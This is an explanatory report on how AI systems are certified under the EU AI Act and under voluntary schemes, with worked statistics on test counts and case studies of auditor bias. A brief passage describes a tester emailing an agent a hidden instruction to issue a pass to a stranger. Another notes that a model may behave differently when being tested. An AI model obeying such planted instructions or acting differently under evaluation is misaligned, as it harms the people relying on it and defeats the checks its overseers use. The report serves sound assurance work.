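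Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. It starts with a general description, which for the lobby version would give the intended purpose, the version number, the cameras and servers it needs, the guards' screen and the instructions for use. A much longer part covers development, where the company has to explain which pre-trained models it took from others and how it changed them, what the system optimises for, where the training photographs came from and who labelled them. The company also has to include its test logs, along with test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

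Other parts cover accuracy (overall and for particular groups of people), foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight, risk management, changes over the system's life and the plan for monitoring it after sale. The provider must also list the harmonised standards it applied, or describe in detail how it met the requirements without them.

Annex IV also requires the company to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. Suppose that in laboratory tests the face-matching software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. At the door, it compares a stranger with 2,000 photographs. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2000, or about 0.2%. In a lobby with 10,000 visitors a day and 500 names on the banned list, the software makes five million comparisons daily and produces about five false alerts.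 If a banned visitor turns up once a week, the guards get about 35 false alerts for each correct one. The one-in-a-million error rate, though accurate, would give a notified body a poor idea of how the lobby version behaves. The company should also report the number of false alerts per day and the share of banned visitors the cameras miss.

The documentation has to include a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider takes responsibility for meeting the requirements. The declaration has to identify the notified body's certificate, which does not yet exist when the provider applies. Annex IV requires the listed items only "as applicable", so an applicant can presumably submit a draft declaration and complete it later.

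Article 11 of the Act lets small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The form shortens the documentation, but the system still has to meet the same requirements. In 2026 the European Union decided to extend the Act's concessions for small firms, where appropriate, to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

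### How the rules limit shopping for a lenient certifier

The declaration prevents the maker of the lobby version from applying to three notified bodies at once and continuing only with the one that raises the fewest difficulties. The company can still compare prices, waiting times or reputations for leniency before it applies, because a provider may choose any notified body except in police and similar cases.

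If one body refuses an application, applying to another is also difficult. According to Osborne Clarke's text, notified bodies must tell each other which quality management approvals and technical documentation certificates they have refused. They must also share relevant information about negative results with bodies that assess the same types of system. A second body would know about the refusal and could ask what the company had changed since.

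The rules are weaker if the company withdraws its application because it expects a refusal. Article 45, which lists what notified bodies must report, covers refusals but does not mention withdrawn applications. EU medical device law requires a manufacturer to declare whether it has withdrawn an earlier application before a decision, and requires the notified body to tell other notified bodies about the withdrawal. The owner of a voluntary scheme could easily adopt a similar rule by requiring applicants to list every earlier application for the same system and its outcome.

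### Applying to a voluntary scheme

The company is not legally required to get a certificate for the door version, but its customers may still want one. AIUC-1 and IEEE CertifAIEd both publish their certification steps, which start from different kinds of evidence.

The door version probably can't be certified under AIUC-1, because the scheme is for agents built on generative models, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. If the company added an agent that reads visitors' emails and issues day passes, that agent could qualify. Sensiba, an American audit firm, begins by defining the agent with the applicant, identifying the people involved and reviewing the system's architecture. According to Schellman, AIUC's team then helps the applicant fill gaps in its policies, working practices and technical safeguards. Next, AIUC tests the agent for failures such as leaked data, invented answers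 and unsafe use of tools. A tester might send the visitor agent an email with a hidden instruction to issue a pass to a stranger. An outside auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

Applicants have to give auditors access to more than their policy documents. Sensiba describes a review of production code, configuration and logs, and tests that use thousands of adversarial prompts. If the tests reveal weaknesses, the applicant deals with them before the auditor completes the final report, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which makes customer-service agents. CompliancePoint estimates that organisations with AI governance already in place may get the certificate in five to ten weeks, so a company starting from nothing should expect to need longer.

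CertifAIEd could cover the door version itself. The company fills in a web form and then meets an IEEE-authorised assessor. According to IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification*, they discuss the scope, the timeframe, the budget and who will take part, so the scheme has no standard duration.

Assessors next draw up an ethics profile. They go through 26 values, such as dignity, trust and fairness, as IEEE explains. For each value, they consider situations in which the product could support or undermine it, and how likely and serious the effects would be. For the door version, they might discuss an employee with a facial injury whom the door refuses every morning, or a manager who uses entry records to check who arrives late. The profile determines which of four sets of criteria apply: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A riskier product usually has to meet more of them.

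The company collects evidence for each criterion, such as system diagrams, screenshots, minutes of meetings and organisation charts. The assessor comments on the evidence, and the company compiles a document called the Case for Ethics, which argues that the system and its use are ethically sound. An independent certifier then reviews the Case.

IEEE publishes some of its prices. Under a cheaper option, a licensed assessor carries out a basic review, and the company pays IEEE $499 a year to appear in a registry of assessed products. The product may carry the logo "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd", although IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification. A buyer could easily mistake this assessment for certification. Upgrading to full certification costs a one-time $2,999, less the listing fee. The assessor's fees are probably extra, since the parties discuss a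 budget separately at the enquiry.

If either scheme would accept a system, AIUC-1 offers stronger evidence about its behaviour, because AIUC attacks the agent itself. CertifAIEd's published process relies on material that the company selects, so a company that overstated its door's accuracy would be more likely to go unnoticed. However, CertifAIEd separates the assessor who advised the applicant from the certifier who decides, while AIUC helps applicants fill gaps, runs the tests and issues the certificate. Schellman only assesses and does not advise, which restores some of that separation for the audit but not for the tests.

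### From application to contract

A certification body that receives an application first has to decide whether it can do the work. For ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* describes an online request followed by a longer application form. The firm uses the answers to work out what technical expertise, how many staff and how many auditor hours it needs. NSAI, the Irish standards body, also sends a questionnaire and bases its proposal on the answers. A vague answer can be expensive, because a certifier that does not know about one version of a system will plan and price an examination of only the version it knows about.

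For product certificates, the 2012 standard ISO/IEC 17065 requires the certifier to confirm before it starts that it has enough information about the applicant and the product, an agreed scope, and the means and competence to carry out the evaluation. It must also resolve any difference between its understanding and the applicant's, for instance over which requirements apply. If it lacks the competence, it must decline. A body that has examined only chatbots should therefore turn down the face matcher unless it can bring in people who know biometrics.

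The company may already have test results and not want to pay for the same tests again. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier may use results from before the application only if it takes responsibility for them and satisfies itself that whoever produced them met the requirements for such work. Even then, a two-year-old laboratory report on the door version would be weak evidence about the lobby version, because faces that a ceiling camera captures from above, in motion and in poor light are harder to match. Under Annex VII, a notified body can accept the provider's own tests, but it must carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with them.

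Existing certificates can save more work than test reports can. Under Osborne Clarke's text, a system is presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it holds a certificate under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme, as far as the certificate covers those requirements. The maker of the lobby version could use such a certificate for its servers and software, but would still have to demonstrate accuracy and human oversight.

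An incomplete file usually causes delay before it leads to refusal, because a notified body can require more evidence or further tests. Annex VII sets no deadline for the body's decision, so a company planning to sell the lobby version in December 2027 needs to apply well before then. If the system fails because of its training data, the company has to retrain it before applying for a new assessment, which could cost far more than supplying missing documents. For ISO/IEC 42001, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, auditors first review the documents and design of the management system, then examine how it works in practice. Applicants should therefore learn of any gaps in their documents during the first stage.

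By this point the certifier may hold trade secrets, security details and photographs of real people. The AI Act requires notified bodies to keep what they obtain confidential, and ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to make legally enforceable commitments to do so. However, other notified bodies learn of refusals, and providers of most Annex III systems must upload a copy of any certificate to the EU database. A company should therefore check that the certificate and its annexes do not reveal sensitive details, such as which camera angles defeat the matching software.

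The two sides then sign an agreement. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the applicant agrees to keep meeting the requirements, give evaluators access to documents, equipment, premises and staff, report changes that could affect conformity, and claim certification only within the certificate's scope. For the lobby version, the agreement should name the software version, the types of camera and the maximum length of the banned list, since a longer list means more false alerts. It should also specify whether the evaluators will work with photographs of real visitors, and who will delete them afterwards.

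## How evaluators examine an AI system and reach a decision

Once both sides have signed the agreement, the certification body plans the examination by deciding which requirements to check, on which version of the system, by what method and with which staff. For the lobby version of the face-matching software, the evaluators would normally begin with the documents, because these help them decide whom to interview and what to test.

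### Turning a requirement into a criterion

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but it does not specify how reliably a face matcher must recognise someone wearing a baseball cap. Evaluators need a criterion that specifies a condition, a measurement and a limit. One criterion for the lobby version might be that the software recognises at least 95 in every 100 people on the banned list who walk through wearing a cap or glasses. Further criteria could cover dim light, crowds and a dirty lens. These criteria would still not cover everything "robust" means, so the evaluators should record the conditions they left out.

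The limit is usually the hardest part to set. Whether 95 in 100 is enough depends on how much harm a missed visitor could do, which is not a technical question. It also depends on how many false alerts the guards will tolerate, because a company can catch more banned visitors by making the software's matching less strict, but this also produces more false alerts. Software that raised the alarm for everybody would pass the criterion above, so a second criterion is needed to limit false alerts.

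Harmonised standards are supposed to help with such choices. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, point out that certification bodies lack objective criteria without suitable standards. Until such standards are available, the provider has to propose and justify its own limits, and the notified body has to judge the justification.

A Swiss project tried to fill part of this gap in 2024. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues, describes a certification scheme that researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences developed with CertX, a certification company. The researchers derived objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents, and gave each objective one or more "means of compliance", which could be a process, a document or a technical method. The version described in the paper had 139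 objectives and 260 means of compliance. The team also identified 95 technical methods for assessing models.

To meet one objective, the applicant had to choose suitable performance and reliability metrics for each task, justify its choice, and state the performance it expected on its training, validation and test data. This gives an evaluator something definite to check, but the applicant still sets the expected performance. Coverage was also uneven. There were 62 objectives for human oversight and two for safety, and fairness and data privacy were planned for later. The researchers cautioned that developers had built most software tools for testing AI models with little connection to regulation, so it was not entirely clear whether the tools suited compliance work.

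### Reading documents and interviewing staff

Suppose the company states in its technical documentation that the lobby version misses 2% of banned visitors. An evaluator would trace that figure to a test report and check the software version, the cameras and the people in the footage. The company may have tested version 2.1 and now sell version 2.4, or it may have filmed with a better camera than its customers own.

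Some faults do not show up in a test report. If the same 400 people appear in the training photographs and the test footage, the 2% was measured on faces the software had already learned from, and the software would probably do worse with strangers. The evaluator has to compare the two datasets to find the overlap.

Interviews help establish whether staff do what the documents describe. If the company's procedure requires an engineer to investigate every complaint about a false alert within five days, the evaluator can ask a support worker to bring up the last three complaints and show what happened to them, which is harder to rehearse than a description of the procedure. Engineers may also mention something nobody thought to write down, such as discarding footage from one badly placed camera before calculating the results. The evaluator should then ask for the discarded footage, because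 an interview answer also needs a record or a test to support it.

### What a notified body can demand

For a voluntary certificate, the evaluators' access depends on the scheme and the contract. A notified body has powers under Annex VII of the AI Act, which become more intrusive as the case requires. In Osborne Clarke's text of points 4.3 to 4.5, they are:

- **Data.** The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and only as far as its task requires. Access can be remote, with security safeguards.
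- **Tests.** The notified body may require further evidence or tests from the provider, and it must test the system itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.
- **The model.** The notified body can get access to the training and trained models, including the relevant parameters, if it needs this to assess conformity. It must first have exhausted all other reasonable means of verification and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets continues to apply.

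In the lobby case, the notified body would probably never reach the last step, because it can learn most of what it needs by running the finished software on footage it chooses. It might be justified in asking to see the model if the software kept missing certain people and neither the data nor further tests explained why. The order of the steps protects the provider's secrets, but it could delay an examination, because the provider can keep arguing that another reasonable means remains.

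### Giving evaluators access securely

Evaluators must keep what they see confidential, but this duty does not stop a thief who obtains an evaluator's login details. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine this problem for the most capable general-purpose models in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They distinguish evaluating these models from conformity assessment, but the security problems are similar.

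The risks they list include model theft, tampering with the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. They rate the severity of each risk for different kinds of access, from querying the model to changing its parameters. Deeper access lets evaluators test more rigorously but carries a greater security risk. With queries alone, evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice of inputs may be biased, and they may misjudge why the model gave an answer.

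Hurel and colleagues recommend established security principles, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a set date. For the lobby version, the company could let two named evaluators examine the training photographs on its own computers for three weeks, with no means of copying them. Google supported the project that produced the framework. The framework came out of three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, so its severity ratings are informed judgements rather than counts of actual incidents.

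When evaluators work on the provider's computers, the provider controls what runs on them. The evaluators should therefore confirm that the software is the version named in the application and bring test footage that the provider has not seen.

### How many tests are enough

If volunteers on a mock banned list walk through the lobby 300 times and the software recognises them every time, evaluators can put an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail, though they cannot conclude that it never fails.

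If the software misses a proportion p of such visitors and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The evaluators can look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes n independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

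| Tests, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes about ten times as many tests, so certifiers can rarely demonstrate very low failure rates by testing alone. If the system fails once, evaluators need 473 tests instead of about 300 to keep the bound below 1%.

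The formula holds only if the tests are independent, and the 300 walks may not be. If ten volunteers each walked through 30 times, and the software recognizes a given face either every time or never, the evaluators have learned little more than they would from ten tests. Ten tests with no failures only bring the bound down to 26%. Having 300 different people walk through once each would be much better.

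The tests also have to resemble real use, because the bound applies only to cases drawn from the same mix of conditions as the tests. Testing volunteers who walk through at noon looking straight ahead reveals little about how the system performs on winter evenings, when people wear hats and arrive in groups. Evaluators can improve the match by drawing test cases at random from footage of real lobbies. They should choose the cases themselves, because an applicant benefits from easy ones.

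Random sampling doesn't help much against people who try to defeat the system. A banned visitor who learns that the software fails when he looks at his phone will do so every time, even if other visitors rarely do. Evaluators therefore also need testers who deliberately search for weaknesses. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, so even a large and realistic set of tests could give too favourable a result.

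### An emotion recognition system assessed by its developers

Autischer and colleagues published a rare complete example of an assessment in January 2026. The system classifies facial expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise for RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's emotions. They took their criteria from a catalogue by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a detailed questionnaire and covers six dimensions of trustworthiness.

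The original software was no longer under development, so the researchers rebuilt it as a baseline. They assessed the baseline for reliability and fairness, improved it and assessed it again. The improved version used a much larger model, an additional set of photographs, and training images altered to imitate poor light, head coverings and blur.

| Measurement | Baseline | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
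| Adjustable parameters in the model | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its predictions | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy of its predictions | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its confidence over the possible answers. With four emotions it can't exceed about 1.39, and the baseline was near that limit, meaning it treated all four as almost equally likely. The existing documents reported accuracy but nothing that indicated this, so the researchers found it only by running tests. They concluded that an assessment based on documents alone can miss serious problems.

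That conclusion is sound, but the researchers also counted the model's higher confidence as an improvement, which is open to question. A reliable model's confidence should match how often it is right. The baseline was right about twice as often as its confidence implied. The improved version, if both figures cover the same images, was about ten percentage points more confident than it should have been. Overconfidence can be worse than underconfidence if someone acts on the output.

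The fairness results were mixed. Accuracy was 69.8% for women and 66.2% for men. It was nearly 70% for faces labelled Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American. For people over 70, it fell to 45.6%, against more than 68% for younger groups. The researchers accepted this gap because they could not find more photographs of older people and because older people were not the installation's main audience. They said the gap would have to be closed before the system could be certified for other uses.

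They judged that the improved system met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions, but they do not explain where their 60% minimum for accuracy came from or why the gaps between groups were acceptable. Accuracy was below 60% for people over 70 and for blurred images (54.9%), so the system passes only if the minimum applies to the average. The two accuracy figures come from different collections of photographs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The demographic labels came from software that estimates race, sex and age from a face, so any errors it made would carry over into the fairness results.

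The same team built, improved and assessed the system, so the study also could not show what an independent examiner would have concluded. For lack of time, it covered only two of the six dimensions, though some of the other four carried as much risk. Autischer and colleagues say the result does not establish compliance with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and does not replace the legal procedure. They found the catalogue more useful as a guide during development, and their results support that.

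### Ofcom's choice of an audit over independent tests

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had to decide whether assessors should run their own tests. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require an online platform to use accredited technology to detect terrorism content or child sexual abuse material. The Act uses "accredited" to describe the technology itself, unlike the ISO/IEC vocabulary. The technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which a government minister approves on Ofcom's advice.

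In December 2024, Ofcom consulted on whether to use only an audit of the developer's evidence or to add independent performance tests. In May 2026, it recommended the audit alone. Its draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026) contains 16 objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Developers answer questions on each objective, and an assessor gives each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, or none if the evidence is missing or appears misleading.

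The score for an objective is the points earned as a percentage of the maximum. A technology needs at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, 60 for each principle and 60 overall. The overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores, with 30% for each of the first three principles and 10% for maintainability. The overall pass mark has no effect, because a technology that scores at least 60 for each principle also scores at least 60 overall.

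Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy proposals* (2026) gives sample questions, one of which covers the technology's overall performance, including its false positive rate (the share of harmless material it wrongly flags). A developer earns 1 point for internal results from limited data and 5 points for independently verified results from large and varied data, broken down by type of content. The draft sets no maximum false positive rate, so the scores mostly reflect how well a developer has measured the technology's accuracy.

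The scoring also lets a developer pass with some bad answers. Ofcom gives five sample questions for performance metrics, worth 25 points in all. If the final scheme used the same five, a developer with full marks on four questions and zero on the fifth would score exactly 80 and pass, even if the zero was for misleading evidence. A scheme owner copying this model should make misleading evidence a ground for refusal.

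Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation wanted common test data. The National Crime Agency thought that testing every technology on the same material could build trust, but asked who could legally supply and store it, since it would include real abuse images. Ofcom replied in *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) that even if it prescribed the data, it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had tested honestly, because they could process the data before or after the test to make the results look better.

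This is a good argument against relying on developers to run a prescribed test, and it applies equally to the results they now submit from tests of their own design. Independent testing would deal with both problems but cost more. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), desk research on 11 older schemes, found that high assurance often requires technical testing, which raises costs and lengthens the timeline. Testing could also come later, since Ofcom will consider having a technology and a platform independently tested together before it requires the platform to use that technology.

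The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The final pass marks may differ from those in the draft.

### When evaluators disagree

Two competent evaluators can read the same evidence and grade it differently, and on Ofcom's scale that difference can decide whether a technology passes an objective. Suppose a developer has three full answers on performance metrics and one weak one, and the evaluators disagree about whether the test data in the fifth answer is "limited" or "comprehensive". The technology passes this objective with a score of 84 if the fifth answer gets 5 points, but fails with a score of 68 if it gets 1 point.

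Ofcom intends its questions to make scoring consistent, and some leave little room for disagreement. For example, a study of performance over less than six months earns 1 point. Scheme owners can also publish worked examples of evidence that deserves each grade, and have two evaluators grade a sample of cases separately before they compare results.

A high agreement rate between evaluators can be misleading, because evaluators who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. If two evaluators each pass 90% of items at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an agreement rate of 85% would be barely better than chance. If evaluators often disagree about one criterion, the scheme owner probably needs to rewrite it.

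Disagreements over test results are easier to resolve. If one laboratory reports that the lobby version misses 2% of banned visitors and another reports 6%, the two can exchange footage and settings and repeat the tests. They may find that one filmed at noon and the other at dusk, in which case both figures are right and the certificate should state the lighting conditions.

### Grading and correcting nonconformities

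For each nonconformity, or unmet requirement, the evaluators should record the requirement, the evidence and the gap between them, so the company can understand the finding and dispute it.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, defines a nonconformity as major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One unsigned test report at the face-matching company would probably be minor. If nobody had signed a report for a year, the auditors could treat the pattern as major, because it suggests that the company's checks do not work. Before granting the certificate, the certifier has to verify that the company has dealt with any major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan for dealing with a minor one.

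Product certification is stricter. ISO/IEC 17065 does not prescribe grades of nonconformity. It requires the certifier to tell the applicant about every nonconformity and, if the applicant wants to continue, to explain what further evaluation is needed to verify the corrections. Annex VII of the AI Act has no category of minor failure either. The notified body issues the certificate if the system conforms and refuses it if not. It can attach conditions to a certificate, but nothing in the annex suggests that it can use them to certify a system that fails a requirement.

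A good correction addresses the cause as well as the fault. If the lobby version misses people in caps, the company could adjust the software until it passes the cap test. It should also find out why nobody noticed earlier, perhaps because the training photographs contained hardly any hats, and check whether headscarves and hoods cause the same problem. Auditors under ISO/IEC 17021-1 may not suggest the cause or the solution, since they would later have to judge their own advice.

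Evaluators need new test cases for the second attempt, because a company that knows which 300 walks its software failed can tune the software to those walks. Retraining may also have made the model worse at something it did well before, so the evaluators should repeat any earlier tests that the change could affect.

Letting a company retake a test weakens the evidence from a pass, even when each attempt uses new cases. Software that misses 1% of banned visitors has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a miss. If the company can try ten times without improving the software, the chance of at least one attempt without a miss rises to about 40%. The evaluators should therefore report every attempt, and the scheme should limit retests or require more tests each time.

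### Independent review and the decision

ISO/IEC 17065 requires the certification body to assign the review and decision that follow an evaluation to people who took no part in it. The same person may both review and decide. Similarly, ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars auditors from deciding on certificates for management systems they audited.

One reason is that people find it hard to see gaps in their own work. The evaluators of the lobby version chose the test conditions, and after several weeks those conditions may seem right to them. A reviewer opening the file for the first time may notice that all 300 walks took place on two sunny mornings. Another reason is that evaluators work closely with the applicant's staff, which can make a refusal awkward. If somebody else decides, the evaluators can report a failure without having to end the project, and the applicant gains less by pressuring them.

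The separation also improves the records. An evaluator deciding alone could rely on an impression that the engineers were competent, but a reviewer needs written evidence. However, the reviewer sees mainly what the evaluators put in the file. If they never tested at dusk and did not record the omission, a hurried reviewer may miss it. Reviewers should therefore have the raw results and enough time and technical knowledge to question them. Reviewers and evaluators also work for the same certification body, which the applicant pays, so the separation does not remove every incentive to approve.

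The decision-maker can grant the certificate, refuse it or ask for more work. Under Annex VII, the notified body decides separately on each of the provider's two applications and must give its conclusions and reasons each time. A certificate for the lobby version would have to state identifying details, the conclusions of the examination and any conditions for validity. The certificate and its annexes must also contain the information others need to evaluate the system's conformity and, where applicable, to control it in use.

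If the notified body refuses to certify a system, it must give detailed reasons. When the training data caused the failure, the decision must explain specifically what was wrong with the data. For example, a finding that only 40 of the 20,000 training photographs showed anyone in a hat would be much more useful to the company than "insufficiently diverse data".

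## Who certifies, who pays them and who checks them

A notified body that refuses to certify the lobby version can usually still charge for the examination, but it may lose the job of certifying the maker's next product and years of fees for surveillance audits. If it accepts a doubtful result, it keeps the customer. If the software later misses a banned visitor, probably nobody will trace the failure back to the examination.

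Most schemes have a conflict of interest, because the applicant usually chooses and pays its examiner. Even without a bribe, an evaluator who wants to keep a client can read a vague criterion generously or skip a test, such as one of how the system performs at dusk.

There is little evidence yet on how often this happens in AI certification, but researchers have studied it in older markets, including pollution audits in India and privacy seals on websites.

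### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, some auditors probably never took the pollution samples, because plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a complete audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000.

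Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private audit firm. For 2009 and 2010, they moved about half of the plants, chosen at random, to a system with these features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
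- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

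Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants that still chose and paid their own auditors. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum.

| Measurement | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
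| Excess of compliant readings in auditors' reports over repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the particle limit, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen it, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the reformed system.

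Plants in the reformed group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished hardest, sometimes by cutting off their electricity. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

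Because the plants got all the changes together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Auditors' reported readings jumped when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise that step. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, since re-checks do little if a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor customers, and a higher fee does little if a plant can pay the auditor on the side.

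### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s, websites could buy a seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine meant to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without seals among roughly half a million popular websites. He judged their trustworthiness using data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

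Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy after Edelman accounted for each site's popularity and type. The same was true when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people it should keep out. Dishonest sites gain more from a seal because visitors have reason to doubt them, and if the certifier barely checks, they can get one as easily as honest sites. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, and it earned a fee for certifying a site but none for turning one away. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that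 none of them required a member to change anything.

The share of TRUSTe members that were untrustworthy seems to have grown, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman had no data on how sites behaved in earlier years, so he judged past members by their later conduct.

BBBOnLine's record makes it harder to blame payment alone. It also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's $7,999, but it examined them more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. With so few sites, that advantage could be chance, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate was in the opposite direction. The stricter checks also made BBBOnLine slow. It had issued 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new applicants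 for its privacy seal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an early version of his paper appeared, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that its members behaved better than other sites.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as sending users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that visitors took the seal as a sign of generally good conduct. That is plausible, and it means his results are better evidence of how people interpret the seal than of whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules.

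### How far the findings apply to AI

An AI certifier that wants repeat business faces the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat. Their example suggests that qualifications, time limits and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to stop certifiers from giving in to it. The size of the effect may differ for AI, however, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other sectors.

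A pollution reading has a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement ten days later. But the result for the lobby version depends on which test conditions the evaluators chose, and two honest evaluators could choose differently. Re-checks would therefore expose a certifier that never ran its tests more easily than one that ran easy tests. Software is simpler to re-check in one respect, because a second laboratory can run exactly the same version on the same footage, whereas a second pollution team has to measure new emissions.

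A scheme owner could have an independent laboratory re-test one in five newly certified systems, chosen at random. A certifier that issued ten careless certificates would then have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of having none of them re-tested. Certifiers also have to face a penalty if they are caught. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, but the owner of a voluntary scheme may be able to do no more than expel the certifier and withdraw certificates.

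The website study applies best to voluntary AI certificates. A company whose agent has a poor record may want a certificate more than a competitor whose customers already trust it, so the companies certified by a scheme with light checks could be worse than the market as a whole. If the law requires every maker of systems like the lobby version to get a certificate, bad makers can't be over-represented among the applicants, but they can still concentrate at the most lenient notified body. A regulator could look for this by comparing how often systems certified by different bodies later fail.

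### Accreditation and the competence of certifiers

Accreditation is the usual safeguard on certifiers. Jacobs and colleagues explain that each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that accredits certifiers and then monitors them. A certifier that fails to satisfy this body can't switch to another accreditor in the same country. This is a clear advantage over a private scheme whose owner approves its own auditors.

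Accreditation assessors typically read a sample of case files and watch the certifier's staff at work. They can notice that nobody on the team understands biometrics, or that every file contains the same copied paragraph. Unlike the engineers in Gujarat, they do not usually retest the certified product, so an accredited certifier could keep good records of tests that were too easy. The applicant also still chooses and pays the certifier, so accreditation deals with incompetence better than with leniency.

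An accreditation covers a particular kind of work, and different standards apply to different kinds:

| Standard | Who it is for | Competence it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspecting products, but not assessing management systems |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditing an organisation's processes |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories | Testing and calibration |
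| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluating a product and, where the scheme requires it, the processes behind it |

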